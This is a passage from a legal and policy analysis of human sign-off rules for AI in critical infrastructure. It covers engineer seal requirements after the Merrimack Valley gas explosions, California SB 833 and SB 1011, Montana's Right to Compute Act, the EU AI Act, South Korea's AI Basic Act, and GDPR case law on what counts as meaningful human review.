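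Responsible charge might have helped here, mainly because it requires an engineer to direct the work and not only stamp it. The company's digital map omitted the sensing lines, but the company said that paper records at its Lawrence office showed them. An engineer who directs a plan from the start, and has to know the system's special requirements, has more reason to ask for those records than a manager who reads the finished plan. The danger was not new, since the NTSB had investigated an almost identical accident in El Paso in 1977. Still, a legal duty to control the work doesn't guarantee that an engineer will do so. The engineer who sealed the Hyatt drawings had not checked them.

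In November 2018 the NTSB recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for all public utility work and require a seal on utility drawings. The state's new law was narrower, covering only gas work that meets a test of material risk, but the NTSB accepted it.

A test of material risk works only if somebody recognises the risk, and Columbia's director of engineering had regarded the work on the day of the accident as routine. Columbia's parent company, NiSource, partly avoided this problem in its new rules by listing features that anybody can count or see. One was a plan for a main replacement involving more than two tie-ins, the points where new pipe joins the existing network. The 2018 project had already completed twelve, so the rule would have required a seal even if nobody had noticed any danger.

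### How many states have ended the exemption?

The NTSB went on to recommend that every other state with an exemption remove it for gas projects. One of its officials, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions*, pointed out that all 50 states require a licence to cut hair. The board first wrote to 31 governors, as NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reported, and later corrected its count to 34 states. Even that may be one too many, because NSPE said that the board had listed Minnesota by mistake. (NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers, represents licensed engineers and has campaigned against these exemptions for decades.)

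Nobody appears to have published a count of the states that have removed the exemption since then. Besides Massachusetts, the clearest change is in Virginia, which only narrowed its exemption. NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020) describes a law, in effect since January 2021, that requires each gas pipeline project to be evaluated for material risk. If a project poses such a risk, a licensed engineer must be in responsible charge. NSPE reads the law as requiring the utility to show why a project is safe enough to go without an engineer. This is better than relying on the utility to notice the danger, although the utility still supplies most of the facts.

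New York's senate passed a similar bill in 2019, and NSPE's *New York Lawmakers Aim to End PE Exemption* (2020) reported that legislators would reintroduce it the following January. New Mexico's legislature, by contrast, passed *New Mexico House Bill HB323* (2025), which adds an exemption from the engineering licence law for rural electric distribution cooperatives.

Gas companies' two main objections, according to NSPE, were that there were too few licensed engineers to do the work and that companies did not want to depend on an engineer who knew less than their own staff. The American Public Gas Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, agreed in its comments on the Massachusetts rule that people with the right knowledge should approve construction drawings, but denied that a licence was the only way to prove that knowledge (APGA, 2019). This is a fair point about competence,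 since a veteran pressure technician might well have spotted the missing sensing lines before an outside engineer did. But the technician has no licence to lose, and a company's own expert may find it harder than an outsider would to refuse the company.

The objections influenced Congress, where a senator dropped a national engineer requirement from his bill to win support from both parties. The federal pipeline regulator then proposed a less strict rule in the Federal Register's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023), which would require qualified people to review and certify construction plans for significant changes that affect pressure control. EnergyWorldNet's *The Distribution Rule Advances* explains that these people could be licensed engineers or "subject matter experts". PHMSA (2026) still listed the final rule as unfinished in August,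 almost eight years after the explosions.

### Can an engineer seal an AI system's design?

In 2025 the state boards, acting through NCEES, adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying (NCEES, 2025). The statement gives boards a common starting point but does not change any state's law. Engineers who want to seal AI-generated plans must still satisfy their state's rule on responsible charge.

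The existing rules are a poor fit for plans produced by AI. Suppose a gas company's AI system produces a complete plan for replacing a main, and a licensed engineer then spends two days checking it and finds nothing wrong. In Nebraska the engineer probably couldn't seal the plan, because they had no part in developing it. In Utah, a thorough review after the work is done is enough only if another licensed professional did the work, and the AI system isn't one. The engineer might argue that the system was a "drafter" under supervision, but that word appears in a list of people, and nobody supervised the system while it worked.

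The engineer's best argument is that the AI system is only a tool. For decades, engineers have sealed designs that rely on structural analysis software, and nobody thinks the software prepared them. But the engineer usually chose the structure and the loads, and the software did the arithmetic. The argument weakens as the system makes more of the choices. If the system decided where to cut the main and in what order, the claim that the engineer "personally prepared" the plan is hard to defend.

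An engineer could stay within the rules by setting the requirements, having the system propose a route, correcting the route, and only then letting the system write the construction steps, checking the sensing lines at each stage. This looks much more like Nebraska's continuous process. But it saves much less time than the company hoped, so there will be pressure to do the two-day check instead and call it supervision.

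An engineer who gives in to that pressure does not escape responsibility by breaking the rule. The court in *Duncan* noted that Missouri made it a crime to seal plans prepared outside the engineer's immediate personal supervision, and that the seal made the engineer responsible for what it covered. An engineer who improperly sealed an AI system's plan there could face prosecution and also be held responsible for the plan.

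### A belief about safety or control of the work

If the same AI system also planned flights, a dispatcher could check one of its plans, conclude that it was safe and sign the release. By signing, the dispatcher states a belief about the flight, and the plan's origin matters only so far as it affects that belief. An engineer who seals a plan, however, states that they controlled how it was produced, so an engineer who lacked that control may not seal the plan even if they are right that it is safe.

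Control is easier to investigate than belief, because it usually leaves a record of drafts, corrections and calculations. The missing strength calculation counted against Duncan. An inspector would have much less evidence of whether a dispatcher believed a flight was safe, unless the dispatcher had written down reasons.

But control takes time. A company plans a pipe replacement over months, so the Massachusetts gas rule can reasonably require both control and a judgment about safety. A grid operator with four minutes to approve an AI system's plan for rerouting power could not honestly claim to have directed the plan's development. At most, a law could require the operator to sign a statement of belief like the dispatcher's, and four minutes may be too short to form a well-founded belief.

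## How are laws on AI in critical infrastructure worded?

Recent laws on AI in infrastructure do not require a licensed human, and most do not require human approval of decisions either. Two California bills by State Senator Jerry McNerney came closest to requiring sign-off, but neither became law. SB 833 covered state agencies, and SB 1011 covered gas and electric utilities. Montana's Right to Compute Act, SB 212, has been in force since April 2025. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act cover AI across the economy and list infrastructure among the uses that need extra safeguards.

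AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) and GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) reproduce the last texts of the two bills. Montana's duty is a single paragraph in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The five texts compare as follows on the six parts of a sign-off requirement.

| | California SB 833 (July 2025 text) | California SB 1011 (May 2026 text) | Montana SB 212 | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
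|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | Any plan or action that the AI system proposes | AI uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important | None | None in infrastructure; people oversee the system as a whole | None; people supervise the system as a whole |
| **Approver** | "A human" | Left to the state utilities commission | Nobody | Nobody; overseers need competence, training and authority | Nobody |
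| **Act required** | Review and approval | Review and approval, in a form the commission sets | Writing a risk policy | Monitoring, with the power to override or stop | Human management and supervision |
| **Knowledge required** | Yearly AI safety training, for oversight staff | Left to the commission | None | The system's abilities and limits | Not specified |
| **Timing** | Before execution, unless that is "substantially disruptive" | Left to the commission | After deployment, with no deadline | During use | During use |
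| **If it is missing** | No penalty | The commission can ban the AI model; breaking its rules is a crime | No penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A correction order, then a fine |
| **Status** | Stopped in committee, August 2026 | Inactive since May 2026 | In force | Infrastructure duties start in December 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

### SB 833: approval unless it disrupts the AI system

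CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows how the bill's text changed. The first version, from February 2025, stated that the legislature intended to prohibit AI "from making a plan or executing a plan on critical infrastructure". A law with that wording would have stopped an AI system from suggesting when to release water from a dam. Later versions let the system make proposals but required a person to approve them.

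By July 2025 the bill applied to any state agency (the "operator") that used AI to run, manage or control access to critical infrastructure. The operator had to ensure that a human watched the system in real time and that a human "reviews and approves any plan or action" the system proposed before it was carried out. The bill therefore required a human in the loop for every decision, however small.

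The exception removes most of this requirement. If the agency's oversight staff decide that prior approval is "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system", the agency must instead review the system's actions "periodically". Danger to the public is not part of this test. Waiting for a person disrupts a fast system more than a slow one, so the agency could most easily drop prior approval for the systems that act fastest.

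It is sensible to exempt some systems from human approval of each decision. California's transport department has used AI to adjust traffic signals in pilot corridors, and nobody could approve every light change. But if an AI system planned releases from a state dam several hours ahead, a person would have plenty of time to check each plan. The staff might still find it disruptive to keep a reviewer on call at night, and the wording would probably let them switch to a monthly review. A much narrower earlier version exempted only existing systems that were critical to state infrastructure, and only if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would destabilise them.

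The agency itself designates the employees who decide. Nobody outside the agency has to agree, and the bill does not require written reasons or define "periodically". The main check is a yearly assessment of the agency's compliance, with a summary for the state's Department of Technology, but the same oversight staff carry it out.

Agencies may not judge themselves strictly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 833* (2025), mentions a survey in which all 198 state bodies that replied reported using no "high-risk" automated decision systems. The committee's staff found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in agencies that manage infrastructure. The survey defined high risk by effects on things like housing and credit, so the answers may have been correct on a narrow reading. An agency could also read "substantially disruptive" narrowly,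 to its own advantage.

SB 833 also does not require the approver to have an engineering licence, an operator's certificate or experience with the equipment. The staff who administer the oversight arrangements must take yearly training in AI safety and risk management, but the bill requires only that "a human" approve the plans, so on a literal reading the approver could be an untrained colleague. Training in AI would also not teach someone to judge engineering questions, such as whether a dam's spillway can take the flow.

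The bill would not have applied to private utilities, which supply most of California's gas and electricity. It probably would not have applied to the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, because the operator is a nonprofit corporation and not a state agency. Even so, the committee's analysis uses the operator's plans to manage power outages with AI as an example. The July text also appears to contain a drafting error. The committee had agreed that critical infrastructure would include systems whose "unintended use" would be debilitating, but the amended bill reads "but not unintended use".

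### Who supported and opposed SB 833

McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in infrastructure, and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". It added that the state would still save money by using AI, and that one mass-casualty event would cost far more than the oversight.

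The recorded opposition, from technology and business associations led by TechNet, concerned a different part of the bill. An earlier version would have made agencies and companies report AI failures, some within four hours. TechNet objected that the reports would expose trade secrets, that the deadlines would distract people from fixing the problem, and that companies could not tell whether the duty covered them. McNerney removed the reporting system in July 2025, and the committee's staff thought this had dealt with the main objection. Industry may have had little reason to oppose an approval rule that bound only state agencies and let them exempt themselves.

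Cost was a more serious obstacle. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that. All agencies together might have spent tens of millions of dollars a year. The state's fire department reported that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not estimate the cost of that oversight.

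The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 and the privacy committee had approved it 15–0, but it then stalled in the appropriations committee for a year. On 13 August 2026 the committee held the bill, which is how such committees usually stop a bill without voting it down. By then, the bill's deadline for agencies to have human oversight in place had already passed, on 1 July 2026.

### SB 1011: a licensed engineer's approval

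McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026 as a second attempt (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The original version came closer than any of the other texts to requiring a certified person to approve AI actions. Under that version, gas and electric utilities could not use a "high-risk" automated decision system unless a human approved each output. If the output was an "engineering decision", the human had to be a licensed engineer. Utilities also could not use high-risk systems that could act on their own.

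The bill defined an engineering decision as one about utility equipment that California's existing licensing law requires a licensed engineer to make or review. This spared the drafters from writing a new list, but it also adopted that law's exemptions. The law largely exempts utilities' own engineering, apart from civil engineering, so the clause might have covered much less than it seemed to.

The requirement for human approval of every output, by contrast, covered too much. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) explained that the term "automated decision system" included equipment that utilities have used for years without any AI, such as automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault has passed, and automatic valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. Neither could work as intended if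 a person had to approve each action first. The bill also required 18 months of testing before use and did not exempt equipment already in service, so utilities might have had to stop relying on working safety devices.

The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated systems. That was a fair criticism of the definition, which McNerney could fix by limiting the bill to AI. That change would still leave open what to do about an AI system that has to act as fast as a recloser.

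### What happened to the four reviewer criteria

In April 2026 McNerney agreed to replace almost the whole bill. The new version no longer required a licensed engineer. Instead, it required the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, to adopt standards by January 2028 for the utilities' use of AI. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists four criteria that everyone who reviewed and approved AI models would have had to meet. The Senate's appropriations committee removed all four in May.

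| Criterion | April 2026 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Relevant expertise in the area of operations that the AI model affects | Removed |
| **Time and information** | Enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output meaningfully | Removed, though utilities still needed enough staff for "meaningful" review |
| **Authority to refuse** | "Unimpeded authority" to reject, change or defer, without adverse consequences for the reviewer | Removed |
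| **Freedom from pressure** | No workflow, performance metric or operational pressure that makes rejection impractical | Removed |

The committee also weakened the staffing rule. The April version required a utility to show in its workforce plan that it had enough reviewers to keep approval from being "rendered nominal by understaffing", while the May version required it to keep whatever staffing the commission judged sufficient.

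The May text also deleted the reference to standing approvals. The April text had required approval rules for any AI model whose recommendations the utility had set to take effect automatically "without case-by-case human review", as well as for models that acted on infrastructure with no approval step and models that could foreseeably injure someone or cut off service. The May text replaced this list with any use that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact", and left the commission to decide what those words cover.

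The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) gives flexibility and lower costs as the reasons for the changes. The argument for flexibility has some merit, because the commission understands grid equipment such as reclosers and could set different rules for a system that searches documents and one that switches power lines. The May text set only minimum requirements for the standards ("at least"), so the commission could have restored all four criteria itself.

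Some of the criteria needed a legislature's backing more than others. A utility has reason to want expert reviewers, since mistakes are expensive. It has less reason to protect an employee who keeps rejecting the output of a system it has just paid for. Authority to refuse and freedom from pressure protect reviewers from their own employer, and a utility would probably argue against both before the commission. The rule on pressure would also have been hard to enforce, because reviewers who approved all 2,000 recommendations might have found them all good or might have had only ten seconds for each.

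The bill's sponsors were mostly unions, including one for engineers, and they cited both safety and jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions warned that small AI errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to wildfires or gas leaks, and that AI might displace the licensed engineers and field staff who would notice those errors. The missing sensing lines in Merrimack Valley lend some support to the warning about maps.

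The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) records the objections to the weaker May version. The state's chamber of commerce argued that the definition of an AI model was still so broad that it would cover decades of ordinary control software. A group of publicly owned southern California utilities complained that its members would have to write an AI policy even if they used no AI. Other opponents doubted that the commission was equipped to regulate AI models. The state board that licenses engineers also opposed the bill, but the analysis does not give its reasons.

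The bill was ready for a full Senate vote when McNerney moved it to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The Senate never voted on it. California's two-year session has since ended, so he would have to reintroduce both of his bills.

### Montana: from human control to a written policy

Montana's legislature also removed the strongest duty from its law before passing it. The introduced text, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), applied to infrastructure that an AI system controlled "in whole or in part". It would have required the deployer to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to test a plan for running the facility without the AI system every year. Even this version did not require anyone to approve the system's actions, so it would have put a human on the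 loop at most.

State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who wrote the bill, requested the amendment that removed these duties, according to the Montana Legislature's text of the amendment. Under the enacted law, the deployer must "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The statute also names "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

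Montana's law requires the policy "after deploying" the AI system, which is odd wording for a safety rule, and sets no deadline. A water company could give an AI system control of its pumps in January and write the policy in December. The Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* described the policy as a fallback if problems arose, but the enacted text does not require a fallback.

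The duty is also narrow. The Montana Legislature's enrolled act, *SB 212* (2025), applies it only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and does not define that term. It exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, as well as technology that gives users information or recommendations in natural language under an acceptable-use policy. An AI assistant that tells a plant's operators which valve to open might therefore be exempt, even if the operators always follow its recommendations.

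Supporters of the enacted version argue that detailed rules on technology go out of date. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises the reference to outside frameworks because it lets the duty change with best practice, "instead of freezing technology in statute". Zolnikov told the Daily Montanan that the state should "open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes his complaint that other states were acting out of "fear-mongering" and being unfair to business. These remarks were about AI laws in general and do not explain why he gave up the duty to restore human control.

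The best argument for the original version is that other kinds of human control depend on it. An engineer can reject an AI system's plan, but the rejection means little if the plant can no longer run without the system. A yearly test would show whether staff still remembered how to run the plant by hand. The duty could have been expensive. A sudden return to manual control could also cause an outage, but the original text addressed that risk by requiring deployers to consider the disruption. The argument that rules become outdated is weak here, because the ability to switch a system off does not depend on how the system works.

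The amendment may also affect later laws. The act lets the state restrict the private use of computing only where the restriction is "narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is the hardest test to meet in American constitutional law. The original text listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the enacted text lists a risk management policy instead. The list is open-ended, and a court would surely accept public safety as compelling. But if a Montana agency required a licensed operator to approve an AI system's actions, a company could point out that the legislature had considered human control and removed it. A later legislature could avoid the problem by overriding the act with a new statute.

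Other states may copy the amended wording. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, lists a risk management policy as a compelling interest in its model *Right to Compute Act*. Critics warn that such laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what state and local governments can regulate, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US*.

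### The EU AI Act: oversight by competent people

The California committee's analysis cited the EU AI Act in support of SB 833. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but, unlike SB 833, does not require anyone to approve an infrastructure decision before it takes effect.

Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

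"Authority" partly covers the power to refuse, the subject of the deleted Californian criterion, though the Act does not expressly protect overseers from being penalised for refusing. "Competence" doesn't require a licence, so a grid company could defend choosing a data analyst, though a certified system operator would probably be a wiser choice.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these articles describe a corrective role. The one basis for requiring a stronger role is Article 14's rule that oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. A regulator could argue that if a system can black out a city in two seconds, nobody could press a stop button in time, so a person must approve its actions beforehand. The provider could reply that fixed limits on what the system may do would be safer than a hurried approval.

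These duties apply to an AI system in infrastructure only if its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The infrastructure entry covers AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It is unclear which systems count as safety components. The Act's introductory recitals describe them as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that description, software that runs a gas network from hour to hour might not qualify. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property. That would cover an AI system able to overpressurise a gas main, and a court should give the definition more weight than a recital.

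The Act contains one true sign-off rule. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the separate verification for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

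This rule does not extend to decisions about running infrastructure. If an AI system at a power station matched an intruder's face to a name, two people would have to confirm the match before the company acted on it, but the Act would not require anyone to approve the same system's decision to disconnect the station from the grid. The difference reflects the drafters' worry about the rights of people whom a machine wrongly identifies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also concerns automated decisions about individuals. The two-person rule assumes that a second reviewer catches what the first one misses, which experiments have not always confirmed.

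The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The Act also largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies another 16 months to install AI systems that may never have to meet Article 14.

### South Korea: supervision as one duty among several

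South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, so its oversight duty is already in force, unlike the EU's. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. A company that provides such a system must have a plan for managing risks, a way to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible, and measures to protect users. It must also have people manage and supervise the system, and keep records of all these measures.

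The Act is less detailed than the EU's Article 14 about what supervisors must be able to do, and it does not require them to hold a licence or approve anything in advance. The government can order a company to correct a violation and, if the company ignores the order, fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A fine that small would matter little to a large utility, though the order itself might matter more.

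### Where these texts fit among American bills

American legislators have written many other human-in-the-loop rules, mostly for healthcare, education and public services. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) sorts them into four groups by the role they give the worker. Khan studies labour policy, so the groups reflect how much power workers keep rather than how much safer the public becomes.

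"Simple human review" bills require a human to be involved but specify little about how. One example is a 2025 Virginia law on AI in criminal justice. SB 833 is another because, although it requires human approval of every action, it neither protects the reviewer nor requires particular expertise. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause under such bills.

"Worker-in-command" bills give workers the right to reject, change or override an AI system's output. Khan puts SB 1011 in this group because its April text would have given workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. The Senate removed that phrase three months before Khan's essay appeared. The May text is closer to simple review and leaves the details to a regulator.

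Other bills give more weight to the human reviewer's own evaluation. McNerney's SB 947 would let an employer use an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to fire somebody only if a human reviewer gathered separate evidence about that person. None of the infrastructure texts has a similar requirement, although it would suit them well. A rule could, for example, require a gas engineer to check an AI system's pressure plan against separate gauge readings.

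Bills in Khan's last group reserve certain tasks for people, such as an Illinois bill that lists the nursing decisions AI may not make. SB 833 was originally in this group because it proposed banning AI planning. Montana's enacted law fits none of Khan's four groups because it gives workers no role.

### Does any law in force require a certified person to approve each AI action?

None of the laws in force here requires a certified human to approve decisions in critical infrastructure, and no general statute elsewhere appears to. The older rules on reactors and gas work reserve only some decisions for licensed people.

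Health insurance offers a closer model. Khan describes a 2026 Washington State law that will require a licensed physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a patient a healthcare benefit. The rule is workable partly because it covers only denials. Software can still approve claims without a doctor, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money but does not leave a patient untreated.

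An infrastructure law could copy this design by letting an AI system lower the pressure in a gas main by itself but requiring a licensed engineer's approval to raise it above a set level. It could also let the system cut power to a damaged line but require a certified operator's approval to restore it. Reclosers would need an exemption, since they restore power automatically. The harder problem is that it is not always clear which action is cautious. Cutting power to a line may prevent a wildfire but also shut down a hospital, and lowering gas pressure too far can put out pilot lights in thousands of homes.

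## When does an approval count in law as a human decision, and who is liable?

If a law reserves a decision for a licensed engineer, and the engineer signs whatever an AI system proposes, a court may have to determine whether the engineer decided anything. Courts have hardly considered this question for infrastructure. They have faced it in cases about decisions affecting individuals, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a driver, because European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. A company accused of breaking that law can argue that a human was involved, so judges and regulators have had to decide what counts as involvement.

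### Article 22 covers decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read the right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains.

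Article 22 would not apply to setting the maximum pressure in a gas main, because that is not a decision about an individual. It could apply if the same gas company let software cut off a household that was predicted not to pay. The rulings therefore do not directly govern how a company runs its network, but their reasoning about when a human's part in a decision is real may still help. That reasoning needs to be applied with some care, because Article 22 protects individuals from unfair treatment, while a sign-off rule for infrastructure protects the public from physical harm. A driver accused of fraud can give the reviewer information the software lacked, but an engineer reviewing the pressure in a gas main has to go and look for the evidence.

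### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase the data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. When the regional data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

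The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It thought the word "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected the applicant. A narrower reading would have left a gap in applicants' protection. SCHUFA would have escaped Article 22 because it only prepared the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

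Utilities and AI suppliers could end up in much the same position. A supplier might say its system only gives advice, and the utility might reply that it can't see how the system works. Under the court's reasoning, the supplier's description would not help it if the utility's engineers followed the advice nearly every time.

However, the court used the refusal rate to assess how much the score affected applicants, not how well loan officers reviewed applications. It did not ask whether the officers read them, and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it took the rate from the Wiesbaden court's description. A high rate of agreement with a system also shows little about the quality of human review unless somebody knows how many of the system's proposals were bad.

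### Uber and Ola: reviewers who left no trace

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it decided three linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber's process seemed sound on paper. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's output. Many sign-off rules are less demanding and require only one approver and no independent evidence.

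The court was not persuaded that the reviews for three of the four drivers counted as human involvement, although the lower court had accepted them. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. TaxiPoint reported that the decisions came from an office in Kraków and that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

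The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made it plausible to the court that a human had really intervened. An interview can give reviewers information that the software lacks, and it is hard to hold one without giving the case some thought. For a gas engineer, the nearest equivalent might be visiting the regulator station or reading a separate gauge.

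Uber lost because it could not show what the employees in Kraków had done, even though nobody proved that they were careless. A gas company that kept only a list of approvals, with names and times, would be in a similar position if a court took the same approach. The drivers could force Uber to explain itself soon after they lost their accounts, but nobody outside a gas company is likely to ask how an engineer reviewed a plan until something has gone wrong.

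The drivers had also asked how the companies' algorithms worked, including, in Ola's case, a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the way the company assigned journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The court largely granted the requests. It ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the rough weight of each, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. But it limited this right to solely automated decisions, which gave companies an awkward incentive to add a human to the process. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, Metikoš (2023) objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading.

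Under the Dutch reading, a company has less to explain if it can show that a person really reviewed the decision. An infrastructure law should not copy this, because the engineer who has to approve an AI system's plan needs the explanation most.

The Dutch data protection authority has since acted in a simpler kind of case. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 over drivers whose accounts had been suspended or closed because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disagrees and plans to appeal. A spokesperson told Sterling that the company's policies include human reviews (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The appeal may therefore depend on whether anybody carried out those reviews and what they involved.

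### Britain's test of "meaningful" involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under section 80, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

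The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they inform the person affected, let that person respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". That may suit loans, because a lender can reverse a wrongful refusal, but it would be a poor model for a gas main, where a challenge after the event would come too late to prevent harm.

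For the intelligence services, the same section uses a weaker test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer approved every recommendation unread, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, because the officer had the opportunity to reject them. The same decisions would probably count as automated under the test of meaningful involvement. A legislator who writes that a human "must be able to reject" an AI system's action has chosen, perhaps unintentionally, a test close to the one for the intelligence services.

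The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, set out its view of meaningful involvement in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM is automated decision-making.) The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to change it
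- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Building the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. The ICO stopped taking comments on the draft guidance in May and does not appear to have published a final version (ICO, 2026).

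In one of the draft's examples, a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its system then accepts or rejects each card. The ICO treats this as the shop's decision, because the system only applies a rule that a human has set. By the same logic, an engineer who gives standing approval for a valve to close whenever the pressure passes a fixed limit has made that decision, even if the engineer is absent when the valve closes. But an engineer who authorises an AI system to choose next winter's maximum pressure has not chosen the pressure, because the system still has to evaluate the evidence. Many cases will fall in between, such as a formula with forty inputs that an engineer approved but could not work through by hand.

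Organisations can misjudge whether humans are making their decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean*. A utility might make the same mistake and sincerely tell a regulator that its engineers make all the decisions.

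In a September 2026 report on AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output. Baum and Laux similarly ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. The committee also recommended an AI bill that would require prior approval for high-risk systems, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

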